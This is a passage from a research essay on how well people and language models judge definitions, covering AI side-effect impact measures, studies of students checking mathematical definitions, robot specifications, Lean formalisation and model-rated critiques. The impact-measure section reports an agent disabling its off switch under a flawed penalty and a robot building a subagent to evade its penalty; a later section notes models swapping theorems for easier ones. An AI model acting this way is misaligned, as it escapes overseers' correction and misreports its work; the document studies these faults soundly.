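Both auxiliary goals here are sensible, but Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and as few as five were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect in a gridworld test. This is remarkable for a definition that contains no information about what people value. But with λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal square in any of their tests, because reaching it ends the episode and gives up every auxiliary reward.

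Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve because they were thinking of an agent that expects its operators to switch it off. Preventing the shutdown would increase what the agent could achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it. Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalising gains can also keep an agent from making improvements that people want.

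Turner and colleagues reported a fault in their own formula, which appears when an agent can disable its off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a point for every step the agent stays on, and the operators will shut it down unless it disables the switch within two steps. With the researchers' usual discount of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, when it should be about 250. In the tests, the version of the agent that used this one-step formula did disable its switch. Looking several steps ahead restores the large penalty.

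### The second robot

Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a more serious objection in early 2020. *Appendix*, his post on how a subagent could get powerful, describes a robot that can build another robot. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, published on 24 February, explains the case in more detail.

In this gridworld, a robot earns its reward when it, or any other robot, reaches a blue button. The single auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and the robot's ability to do so depends on how far away it is. Moving towards the red button or away from it therefore costs something. Next to the robot lie the parts for a second one. The first robot assembles them and gives the new machine this program:

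1. For two turns, do nothing.
2. After that, do anything.

Building the second robot incurs no penalty, because the first robot is still the same distance from the red button and nothing would block it if it set out now. From then on, the first robot does nothing. Its behavior matches the baseline, so the penalty is zero at every step, wherever the second robot goes.

A baseline in which the agent has never done anything constrains the two robots more, but the first can still get around the penalty by building the second. In another layout, the penalty forces the first robot to spend 28 turns in a winding corridor so that it never gets too close to the red button. The second robot can go straight to the blue button in nine turns, so building it saves time if construction takes fewer than 19. The second robot can't press the red button without incurring a penalty, but it can pass right by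 it. Armstrong concluded that the penalty, which is meant to limit an agent's power to do something, now only forbids the act itself.

Armstrong also thought that the second robot was not essential. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so an agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. A robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can walk straight past the red button without raising the penalty, because it could never have reached the button. Turner replied to Armstrong's post, agreeing that this was an important problem. He wrote that the agent can make the formal measure of its power stop matching its actual power, and called this the main open challenge in the field. He still expected a clean formula for power to exist.

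A repair would have to count the second robot's actions. Someone suggested auxiliary goals that would reveal the second robot's creation, but Armstrong, in a comment on his post *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, objected that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he felt was an unsolvable problem. The detailed post gives the example of a boulder that the robot launches past the red button. It is hard to say what it would mean for the boulder to have "decided" to go to the button instead. The proposer replied that the agent would only need to recognise the state before the second robot existed, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

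### Who found the faults

| Definition | Example of the fault | Who published it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | taking away the sushi | Amodei and colleagues, in discussing the idea; Krakovna and colleagues built the test | none |
| Inaction baseline | putting the rescued vase back | Krakovna and colleagues, 2018 | about a year from Armstrong and Levinstein's paper |
| Stepwise baseline | spilling coffee in the car | Krakovna and colleagues, 2019 | less than a year |
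| One-step AUP penalty | disabling the off switch | Turner and colleagues, the proposers | none |
| AUP in general | building a second robot | Armstrong, 2020 | about a year |

The last lag runs from February 2019, when Turner and colleagues first posted *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Turner had presented an earlier version in the 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, listing several ways to cheat the penalty and adding that there were probably more. One was to build a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows the agent whatever observations keep the penalty at zero. This is close to Armstrong's second robot, and a commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post said the argument sounded like one they had made in a comment on Turner's post.

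These lags are shorter than almost all the others in this history, probably because nobody in the group assumed a definition was correct. The proposers looked for and published counterexamples to their own definitions, and some of the critics were proposers themselves. Nearly all the counterexamples are also easy to follow. For instance, a reader who could not have devised relative reachability can quickly see that a robot should not smash a vase it has just rescued.

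But the researchers had weaker means of finding faults than cryptographers do. The SSH attack exploited details of a working program that the definition left out. A gridworld contains only what its designer put in it, and Krakovna and colleagues built theirs to show three bad incentives they had already thought of. They called avoiding these behaviours "a bare minimum" and allowed that there might be others. None of the gridworlds in their paper or Turner's contained the parts for a second robot, so no score could have exposed Armstrong's objection, which he found by argument. Thieves and spies also had nothing to gain from attacking these definitions, and nobody had built an agent capable enough to do it unprompted.

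Without attackers, the researchers had to decide what counted as a good enough reason for confidence. In the discussion of Turner's 2018 post, a critic described a recurring disagreement with Turner. The critic would point out that part of the definition did not fit the concept of impact, and Turner would show that another part prevented any harm in that case. The critic would answer that a definition that misses the concept will probably fail in some case neither of them had imagined. The example of the second robot supports the critic's view. Another comment pointed out a weakness of judging definitions by a list of requirements. A penalty fixed at 1.01 for every action met all but one item on Turner's published list. Under Turner's rules, an agent never takes an action with a penalty above 1, so this agent would be perfectly safe but would never do anything.

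### What became of the definitions

Part of the trouble was the notion of a side effect itself. The researchers had hoped for a measure that did not depend on human values, but people object to some changes and not others. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. If she is right, no choice of baseline and deviation measure will be enough to define side effects, although a measure that needs only a little information about values might still be easier to build than a full account of them.

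Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly borrows parts of these definitions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for an agent that should avoid damage while helping others, partly because doing nothing then incurs no penalty, the property that Armstrong's first robot exploits. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures work only in fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require an agent's surroundings to be fully observable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) compares its own baseline value with the do-nothing baselines of earlier work, but notes that side-effects research uses baselines to limit what an agent changes, not to judge how well it performs.

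*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the most direct successor to AUP, keeps the form of its formula but replaces the Q-values with any user-chosen scoring function. Its method adjusts λ during operation in response to bad outcomes, which guarantees a limit on how often they happen in the long run. Whoever decides which outcomes are bad then faces the difficulty of defining a side effect.

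*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applied a side-effect penalty to language-model agents that did one another favours that could damage an absent team's work. Penalising the harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the rate at which agents granted favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty needed no general definition of side effects because the researchers had decided in advance whose work the agents must not damage.

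## How well people check formal definitions and specifications

Experimenters can measure how often people misjudge definitions by choosing ones whose faults they already know and showing them to people who don't. Historical cases such as k-anonymity, von Mises's collectives and the early definitions of security can't provide error rates, because nobody knew the right verdicts at the time. The participants in the experiments are mostly students, trainee teachers and members of the public, so the results may not apply to the best specialists.

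### Students, teachers and mathematicians

Zaslavsky and Shir (2005), in *Students' Conceptions of a Mathematical Definition*, gave four advanced 12th-grade students several possible definitions of four mathematical concepts, two from geometry and two from analysis, and recorded their arguments about which to accept. The sample is too small and selective to estimate an error rate, but the study shows what people consider when they judge a definition. The students considered logic, clarity, and whether a definition fitted their mental picture of the object. They mostly reasoned from what a definition is supposed to do when judging the geometric concepts, and mostly tried examples for the analytic ones.

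People can easily reject a correct definition because it conflicts with their mental picture. Someone who imagines a rectangle as longer than it is wide will object to a definition that includes squares. People can also accept an incorrect definition because it is clear. In *Students Talk About Prime* (2015), pairs of college students decided which statements on a list could serve as definitions of a prime number. Some preferred definitions that were easy to use, and others preferred definitions that were unambiguous. "A number divisible only by 1 and itself" meets both criteria, but it includes the number 1, which mathematicians exclude.

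Experts may not accurately describe how they make sense of definitions. *How Do Mathematicians Make Sense of Definitions?* (2011) reports a pilot study in which university mathematicians said what helps them understand a new definition, then worked on one while researchers watched. The emphasis they put on examples while working differed noticeably from what they had described. The results were preliminary, and the task was to understand a definition, not to approve or reject it. But the mismatch is a reason not to rely on good reviewers' own accounts of their method when training other people, or AI systems, to review.

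*Pre-service Secondary Mathematics Teachers Making Sense of Definitions of Functions* (2012) reports how 23 of Joshua Chesler's students handled definitions in a final-year university course, taken mostly by people who planned to become mathematics teachers. One homework problem asked whether two textbook definitions of a function were equivalent. A calculus book defined a function as a rule that assigns a definite output number to each of certain input numbers. An algebra book defined it as a relation, meaning a set of ordered pairs, that pairs each input with exactly one output. The definitions are not equivalent, because the calculus book allows only numbers. For example, matching each American state with its capital city is a function only by the algebra book's definition.

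Of the 22 students who answered, 12 said that the definitions were equivalent, and one said that they were in one sense but not in another. Nine (41%) correctly said that they were not, but four of these nine gave the wrong reason, thinking that "a definite output" allowed more than one output. Only five students (23%) had found the real difference. The class had already worked in groups to compare definitions of functions, and students were free to work on the homework together.

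In a take-home exam, Chesler gave students a school textbook's definition of a rational function: an equation of the form f(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p and q are polynomials and q(x) ≠ 0. The condition has to mean that q is not zero everywhere, because 1/x is a rational function even though its denominator is zero at x = 0. The exam question mentioned 1/x as a hint, but only six of 22 students worked out the meaning. Fourteen took the condition as a restriction on the values of x. Chesler thought this might reflect more on the textbook's wording than on the students.

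The textbook's definition had another fault, which students could choose to repair. Read literally, it excludes 3x⁻³ + 2x⁻¹ − 5x², which equals (3 + 2x² − 5x⁵)/x³ but is not written as a fraction. Eight students tried to repair the definition, and six succeeded by changing "of the form" to something like "which can be written in the form". So the students did better at repairing the definition than at working out what one of its conditions meant, which is the opposite of what the generation–verification gap would predict. The comparison is loose, though, because the exam had already pointed out the fault, the eight students had chosen this question over another, and the repair took only a few words.

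In a study Chesler also reviewed, trainee teachers wrote 140 definitions of a square, and the researchers, Rina Zazkis and Roza Leikin, judged about 40% of them inappropriate. In an earlier study, Shir and Zaslavsky asked 24 mathematics teachers whether definitions of a square were equivalent and found their judgements inconsistent, especially for definitions that describe how to construct a square. Both studies concern squares, but the people, questions and scoring differ, so the results don't show which task is harder. None of these studies compared how well the same people defined a concept with how well they judged someone else's definition of it.

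In *Interactions between defining, explaining and classifying*, Alcock and Simpson compared people who wrote a definition with people who read one, but the test had them check examples against the definition, not evaluate it. They asked 132 first-year students at a British university, who had learned the formal definitions four weeks earlier, to sort 15 sequences of numbers into increasing, decreasing, both or neither. By one standard version, a sequence is increasing if each term is at least as large as the one before, so 3, 3, 3, … is both increasing and decreasing. Before sorting, some students wrote a definition, some explained the terms in their own words, and some studied the formal definition. The others sorted the sequences first.

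| Task before sorting | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Explain the terms | 13.4 |
| Write a definition | 12.4 |
| Study the formal definition | 11.8 |
| None | 10.6 |

Students who had just read the correct definition did significantly worse at sorting examples than students who had explained the terms for themselves. Alcock and Simpson suggest that explaining makes people settle on a meaning, while reading may not. Someone overseeing an AI system that writes definitions is in the same position as the students who read one. Looking at awkward examples also made students' explanations worse. On a scale from 0 to 2, explanations written before the sorting averaged 1.31, and those written after it averaged 0.72.

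### Rules for a robot

Engineers have a similar problem when they state what a machine may do. A formal specification is a set of exact rules that defines acceptable behaviour for a program or robot. Software can often check whether the machine follows the rules, but someone still has to judge whether the rules express what people want.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about time. It uses G for "at every moment in this interval" and F for "at some moment in this interval". Suppose a robot wins a game if it reaches a flag within 30 steps and never comes next to a guard, and an engineer gives it these rules:

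F[0, 30] (the robot is at the flag)

G[0, 20] (the robot is at least two squares from every guard)

Most routes that come to mind are short, satisfy both rules and win. But a robot can also satisfy both rules and lose, for example by brushing past a guard at step 25 and reaching the flag at step 28.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people notice these faults. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom they classed as familiar with formal methods, the field that develops such notations. Each participant read 30 specifications for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid, and judged whether each one guaranteed a win, ruled out every plan, or allowed a plan that loses.

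On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Choosing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but approving every specification without reading it would have scored about 50%, because half of them did guarantee a win. Participants' errors leaned towards approval, and they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Such a plan shows only that the specification permits a win, and an evaluator also needs to know whether it permits a loss.

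The notation was probably not the main obstacle. Some participants saw the rules sometimes as formulas and sometimes as English text or a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Nor did the length of the rules or how deeply they were nested, although all the specifications were short compared with those used for real robots.

Participants more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and those classed as familiar were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Older studies that Siu and colleagues review also suggest that training has limited benefits. Rick Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language, often applied habits from everyday language instead of logic. Short courses helped them read specifications but not interpret them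 correctly, and years of experience best predicted accuracy. Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer found that students taking a course on specifications correctly interpreted 89% of Z's symbols, but only 79% of its logical implications and 63% of its incomplete operations.

People do better when they only have to judge one case. Ben Greenman and colleagues showed students and researchers a single sequence of events and a formula in a related logic, and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. These participants were right more often than those who had to consider every plan the rules allowed, but they also had more training and only two answers to choose from. Siu and colleagues' reanalysis found that Greenman's participants still had the clearest trouble with sequences that did not satisfy the formula.

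Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), a team that included Siu, tried to improve people's checking in a follow-up study, *STL*, by having them work through examples. Fifty-five adults each judged up to ten specifications for a simpler game, this time as either valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. One group only gave verdicts. The others had to support theirs by steering the robot around the grid. They had to produce three routes that satisfied the rules and won to call a specification valid, or one that satisfied the rules and lost to call it invalid. For one of these groups, a program checked whether each route satisfied the rules.

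| Group | Correct verdicts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Verdict with routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Verdict with routes, checked by a program | 67% | 40 minutes |

The extra work of finding three winning routes roughly doubled the time people spent and did not significantly improve their accuracy. In the group without a checking program, about a third of the routes broke the rules. People who wrongly approved a faulty specification, however, tended to have found routes that did follow its rules. They understood the rules well enough to find three ways to win, but missed that the rules also allowed a way to lose. Three examples that work are weak evidence that a specification is correct, and weaker when the reviewer chose them because they work.

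One participant described a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is how an attacker reads a security definition. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people whose jobs involve finding edge cases, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, might do better than experts in logic, and that software could generate borderline routes for people to examine. Siu and colleagues suggest countering the habit of approving by asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is.

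The participants were mostly novices and had a single session, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to real robots. But the game was easier in one respect than evaluating a definition of privacy or knowledge, because everyone knew what counted as winning and nobody disputed it. Engineers have rarely run such tests. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone.

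### What Lean leaves to the reader

Mathematics seems to offer a better division of labour. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable AI system wrote it. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that this makes it practical for humans to oversee long arguments written by AI systems. The paper's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof takes hundreds of pages, but the theorem fits on one line. If Lean has checked the proof, a reader only has to confirm that the theorem in Lean means the same as the theorem in English.

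In Miranda's account, the reader has to understand "the statement, the definitions, and the assumptions", which is far less than the whole proof. This saves a lot of work, and the saving grows with the length of the proof. But the remaining work is mostly evaluating definitions, the task that caused trouble in Chesler's classroom. Miranda also accepts that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all.

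AI systems can produce that combination without anyone intending it. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warned on a mailing list for safety engineers that language models sometimes replace a theorem with one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are the same. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 lecture, has a miniature example. Someone wants to prove that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, and writes this in Lean instead:

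For every whole number p, if p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd.

Lean accepts a short proof of this theorem because 4 is not prime. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true but has no content. The problem is easy to see here, but in a long theorem the conflicting conditions may be far apart or hidden inside the definitions the theorem uses.

### A definition that compiles and is wrong

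Definitions can go wrong in the same way, and the lecture has the materials for a good case. Suppose someone defines the square root of a real number x as

root(x) = exp(½ log x)

where exp is the exponential function and log is the natural logarithm. This is a standard identity, and for positive numbers it is correct. On paper it has no value at x = 0, because zero has no logarithm, and a careful reader would spot the gap. But in Lean the logarithm has to return some number for every input, and Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, sets log 0 equal to 0 by convention. So Lean accepts the definition, and the gap turns into a wrong answer.

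| x | Correct square root | root(x) in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | exp(0) = 1 |

This definition makes root(x) an exponential, which is always positive. Lean's kernel will therefore accept a proof that root(x) is greater than zero for every x, even though the square root of zero is zero.

A common way to catch such faults is to prove basic facts that should hold of the object. Here the obvious fact is that root(x) × root(x) = x for every x ≥ 0. The proof works for positive x, because the exponential undoes the logarithm, but at x = 0 it would require 1 = 0, which exposes the fault. This method works only if the person picks a revealing fact and states it for the right range. For example, root(xy) = root(x) × root(y) for all positive x and y is also a reasonable test, but the faulty definition passes it.

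The square root is the only function on the numbers from zero upwards that is never negative and always gives x when squared, so a proposed definition with both properties must be right. But those two properties together are the accepted definition, so this is again checking against a definition. Someone who proposes a new concept has no accepted definition to check it against. They can prove that it has the properties they thought to ask for, as Sweeney could have proved many true things about k-anonymity.

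Another check is to translate the Lean text back into ordinary language and compare it with the original. The lecture describes a project that built every function on a scientific calculator out of a single operation and verified the construction in Lean. One AI system searched for proofs, and a different one translated the results into prose. This check would probably miss the error in the faulty square root, because a faithful translation, "the exponential of half the logarithm of x", sounds right to anyone who doesn't know what Lean does with log 0. The project avoided the problem by having its own evaluation procedure return no value for the logarithm of zero or a negative number, and by stating its claims only where a value exists.

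These problems are more pressing at scale. According to the lecture, Google DeepMind automatically translated about a million competition problems into Lean to train its AlphaProof system, and the Goedel-Prover team translated 1.64 million statements. If only 1% of the Goedel-Prover statements were wrong, there would be 16,400 faulty statements, and Lean might accept any of them. A few bad training problems may do little harm, but a bad definition in a library is worse because every theorem that uses it inherits the fault.

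### How much is left to read

Fermat's Last Theorem is a favourable example for Miranda's argument because its statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. Most modern theorems rest on long chains of definitions. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and one of Lean's best-known advocates, gave an example in late 2025. Peter Scholze had challenged Lean's users to verify one of his theorems. The written proof took fewer than ten lines to reduce the theorem to a statement about undergraduate-level objects, then about eight pages to prove that statement. Volunteers formalised the eight pages in six months, but the reduction took over a year, partly because Lean's library did not yet have one of the notions in the theorem.

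Buzzard has estimated that formalising the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, would take about a thousand definitions. Commelin (2026), in *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, would have guessed at least ten times as many. Mathlib then had 124,201 definitions, and Commelin had the impression that it covered at most a tenth of what was needed. On Buzzard's figure, that would mean about a thousand Lean definitions for each concept that a mathematician would count as one definition. Nobody has to read all of them to check a single theorem, and a definition that experts have reviewed once can serve thousands of theorems. But the reader of a new theorem in a specialised field may have to trust many definitions that few people have examined. According to the listing for Xena's *Formalising modern research mathematics in real time*, a post on Buzzard's blog, his team has a dataset of 50 Lean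 statements, each for an important recent theorem from the *Annals*.

Chow (2025) argues in *Mathlib as a source of definitions* that no formal procedure can settle whether a formal definition correctly expresses an informal concept. Proving the match would require formalising the concept first, which raises the same question about that formalisation. Chow connects this with Buzzard's view that writing formal definitions can't be completely automated. The argument implies that neither a person nor an AI system can replace the judgement with a proof, but not that an AI system would judge definitions worse than a person.

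Chow grants that in practice mathematicians rarely disagree about whether a formalisation is right, but he cites consistency as a real dispute. The logician Sergei Artemov has argued that the standard formal version of consistency does not capture what Hilbert meant by it. Using another version, Artemov gives a proof within ordinary arithmetic that arithmetic is consistent, a result that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem seems to rule out. Chow's more routine example is that the concept of a group has several formal versions. Buzzard saw no reason to care about this, because the main theorems about groups hold whichever version one picks.

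This is a good answer for groups, which mathematicians have used for well over a century. It helps less with new definitions, or with readers who don't know Lean's conventions. In the same discussion, James Hanson complained that Mathlib often has to define things in ways that mathematicians don't. It sets 1/0 equal to 0, keeps separate definitions for groups written with multiplication and with addition, and has two versions of an object that specialists in functional analysis think of as one. A reviewer therefore has to know both the mathematics and the software's conventions, and anyone who knew only the mathematics would miss the faulty square root.

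Experts can catch errors when they know where definitions tend to fail. In early 2026, Lean users discussed how to define reductive groups, a family of symmetry groups important in number theory. One participant rejected a candidate definition because, if they had understood it correctly, it seemed to be wrong in characteristic p (number systems where adding p copies of 1 gives 0). The planned applications needed the definition to work there.

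Other faults show up only when people use a definition. Johannes Schmitt, another participant in the discussion with Chow, remembered hearing about an established Mathlib definition that compiled but had quirks that made it hard to work with. When contributors replaced it, many proofs that relied on it broke, and people had to fix them by hand.

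## Experiments with expert raters and language models

Siu and colleagues could score their participants' verdicts as right or wrong because the rules of capture the flag determine who wins. No comparable rules settle whether a definition captures knowledge or privacy. Experimenters have to use people's judgements as the standard, so they first need to know how well those judgements agree.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

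*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents 951 critiques of 442 texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Six people rated the critiques so that researchers could test language models against the ratings. The dataset is about what Cooper and colleagues call conceptual questions, which have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by debating arguments. One of their examples is whether a formalisation faithfully represents an intuitive concept, which is what someone evaluating a definition has to decide.

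The project relies on the thesis that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially when the evaluator can see what the argument is replying to. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that does the most good. A critic objects that the theory has problems if the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that this objection is hard to argue with, that it hardly matters if Alice was discussing only finite amounts, and that it is less central than an objection based on cases where our moral judgements seem to depend on more than consequences. Philosophers have settled few large debates, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important. If the thesis is right, it should be easier to judge a counterexample to k-anonymity than to judge whether k-anonymity captures privacy.

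Each rating consists of seven numbers from 0 to 1:

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | how much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | how precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | how much of it contributes nothing |
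| Single issue | whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | how good it is, starting from centrality × strength |

A critique with a centrality of 0.5 and a strength of 0.5 should lower the confidence of someone who fully accepted the position by a quarter, since the product of the two is 0.25.

One position in the dataset claims to derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is, which many philosophers think is impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails, though it sounds right, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it whether or not Bertie had any such duty. Three raters gave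 the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a language model from Anthropic, gave it 0.9. Another critique objects that the second premise implies, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

The rubric also includes conventions for cases where raters would otherwise disagree. If a position has two equally plausible readings and a critique refutes only one of them, the critique gets a very low score. Bob's table might therefore score badly as a critique of k-anonymity, since it refutes the claim that the definition hides people's illnesses but not the claim that it hides their identities. The convention makes it easier for raters to agree, but a hospital about to publish its records needs to know about Bob's table whichever reading is meant.

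### How far the raters agreed

To find out how much the ratings depend on the rater, Cooper and colleagues chose 52 critiques of 19 positions at random. Four people rated all of them, and two others rated 43 and 23, without seeing one another's ratings. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the critique itself, not because others disagreed.

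The distance between two people's ratings of a critique is a weighted average of their differences on the scales. The overall score counts for half and the product of centrality and strength for a fifth. Correctness and clarity count for a tenth each, and the other two scales for a twentieth each. In one example, the position is that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and claims that they are equally unfree to walk. Emery Cooper gave it 0.30 for strength, 0.34 for correctness and 0.35 overall. Caspar Oesterheld gave it 0.83, 0.95 and 0.78, and a clarity score 0.14 below hers. Both gave it full marks for centrality, so the distance between them is

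0.5 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.40

Across the 52 critiques, the average distances from the raters' final average were much smaller:

| Ratings | Average distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Each rater, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Each rater, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Rechecking ratings, like discussing them, brought people closer to agreement. Emery Cooper checked most of her ratings a second time before she saw anyone else's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best language models' verdicts while she did this, but felt that they helped little compared with looking again.

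The table makes the people look slightly better than they are, because each person's final ratings are part of the average and GPT-5's are not. A comparison without this problem gives a similar result. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's ratings were 0.139 away from Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5's were 0.208 away.

Large disagreements most often arose because raters had interpreted the position or the critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail from a refutation. The raters could usually resolve these by talking, but three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. In another, they disagreed about how intuitively compelling the comparison between the two people without legs was. The third concerned a proposal to give every district the same ethnic mix, and the critique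 that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken this into account, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

These results fit the thesis, but they don't test its comparative part, because the raters did not also score conclusions under the same conditions. The best evidence is a single critique that the raters largely agreed was strong or weak to the same degree, while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct.

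Agreement among raters also doesn't show that their ratings are correct. Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and those four made 95% of the ratings, with Emery Cooper alone making 65%. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more. Raters with similar training can all miss the same flaw. In 2002, readers of Sweeney's paper might have given k-anonymity very consistent scores without any of them comparing the diagnoses in her table.

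Rating a critique is also easier than evaluating a definition, because someone has already found the objection. The rater has to decide whether the objection succeeds, but doesn't have to establish that a position has no faults.

### Language models as raters

Cooper and colleagues also had about forty language models rate the critiques. When a model ranked two critiques of the same position in the opposite order from Emery Cooper, it received a penalty equal to the difference between her overall scores for them. Random guessing gave an average penalty of 0.173. GPT-5, the newest model tested, did best with 0.080, and newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones. These scores describe the models of 2025.

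Many recent models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out long reasoning before they answer. In ten comparisons of a model with and without it, thinking reduced the penalty in six, increased it in three and made no difference in one. No change was larger than 0.015, which is within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this mode mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over. The result is slight evidence against Carlsmith's hope that good judgement on checkable tasks will extend to conceptual ones.

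The scores may also overstate the models' judgement. Models wrote half of the critiques in the dataset, and these are mostly weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising who wrote a critique. The human raters could not see the source either, but they could often guess it.

### Counterexamples from a language model

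Drucker and Mahowald (2026), a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, experimented directly on definitions in *The Counterexample Game*. They began with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a language model invented a counterexample, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the process repeated. The main version used Claude Opus 4.5 for both roles, with six separate runs of ten rounds for each concept.

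Five people, the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy, then judged whether 60 of the counterexamples were valid, meaning that the definition got the case wrong. They did not know which round each counterexample came from. On average they judged 32% to be valid, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same counterexamples.

All five people and Opus accepted a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing as a counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun", since poker is still a game. They all rejected a counterexample to a definition of a neighbour as someone who lives close by, in which a rural family's nearest neighbour is two miles away, because two miles can count as close in the countryside. Four of the five people rejected children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of a game, but Opus accepted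 it and appealed to the opinions of developmental psychologists and game theorists.

The published figures are enough to reconstruct how the 300 individual judgements (five people, 60 counterexamples) compared with Opus's:

| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepted | 84 | 12 |
| Person rejected | 96 | 108 |

People agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections of counterexamples, but with only 47% of its acceptances. Someone who used Opus to screen the counterexamples would therefore lose few good ones, but would still reject about half of those that got through.

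People also disagreed with one another. Pairs of people gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the counterexamples, but two people who each accepted 32% at random would both accept 10% and both reject 46%, and so agree on 56%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 for pairs of people and was 0.42 between Opus and the people's majority verdict. Opus therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, though it accepted counterexamples much more often.

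This complicates the idea that counterexamples are easy to confirm once someone has found them. Gettier's cases were easy to confirm, but philosophers remember them because they convinced almost everyone. The raters in this experiment saw unfiltered counterexamples, and most of these did not convince them. They disagreed even about a simple case, a mother telling her child "You left the milk out again", which was offered against the definition of accusing someone as saying that they did something wrong. Three thought the case refuted the definition, one thought the definition handled it correctly, and one thought the definition was ambiguous. An overseer with an AI assistant that points out flaws would have to judge many cases like these, which makes Leike's second level of tasks look harder than checking a bug.

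The repairs didn't help much. In a longer version, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus, rating the definitions for accuracy, found a modest improvement over the first two rounds and none afterwards. The share of counterexamples it considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. The flat accuracy ratings suggest that the models were running out of good objections, rather than that the definitions were getting harder to refute. The later definitions tended to be lists of special cases, and the models repeatedly added and removed some conditions. The requirement that an expert understand principles, rather than just know facts, appeared or disappeared about four times per run. Letting the models see all the earlier counterexamples and repairs made little difference.

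Definitions of knowledge also grew more complicated after 1963, but philosophers kept finding counterexamples that others accepted. Drucker and Mahowald did not test people at the same game over a few hours, so we can't tell from their results whether the models did worse than a group of graduate students would.

### Three kinds of gap

Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers who study language models use the term "generation–verification gap" for several different phenomena, and propose a taxonomy:

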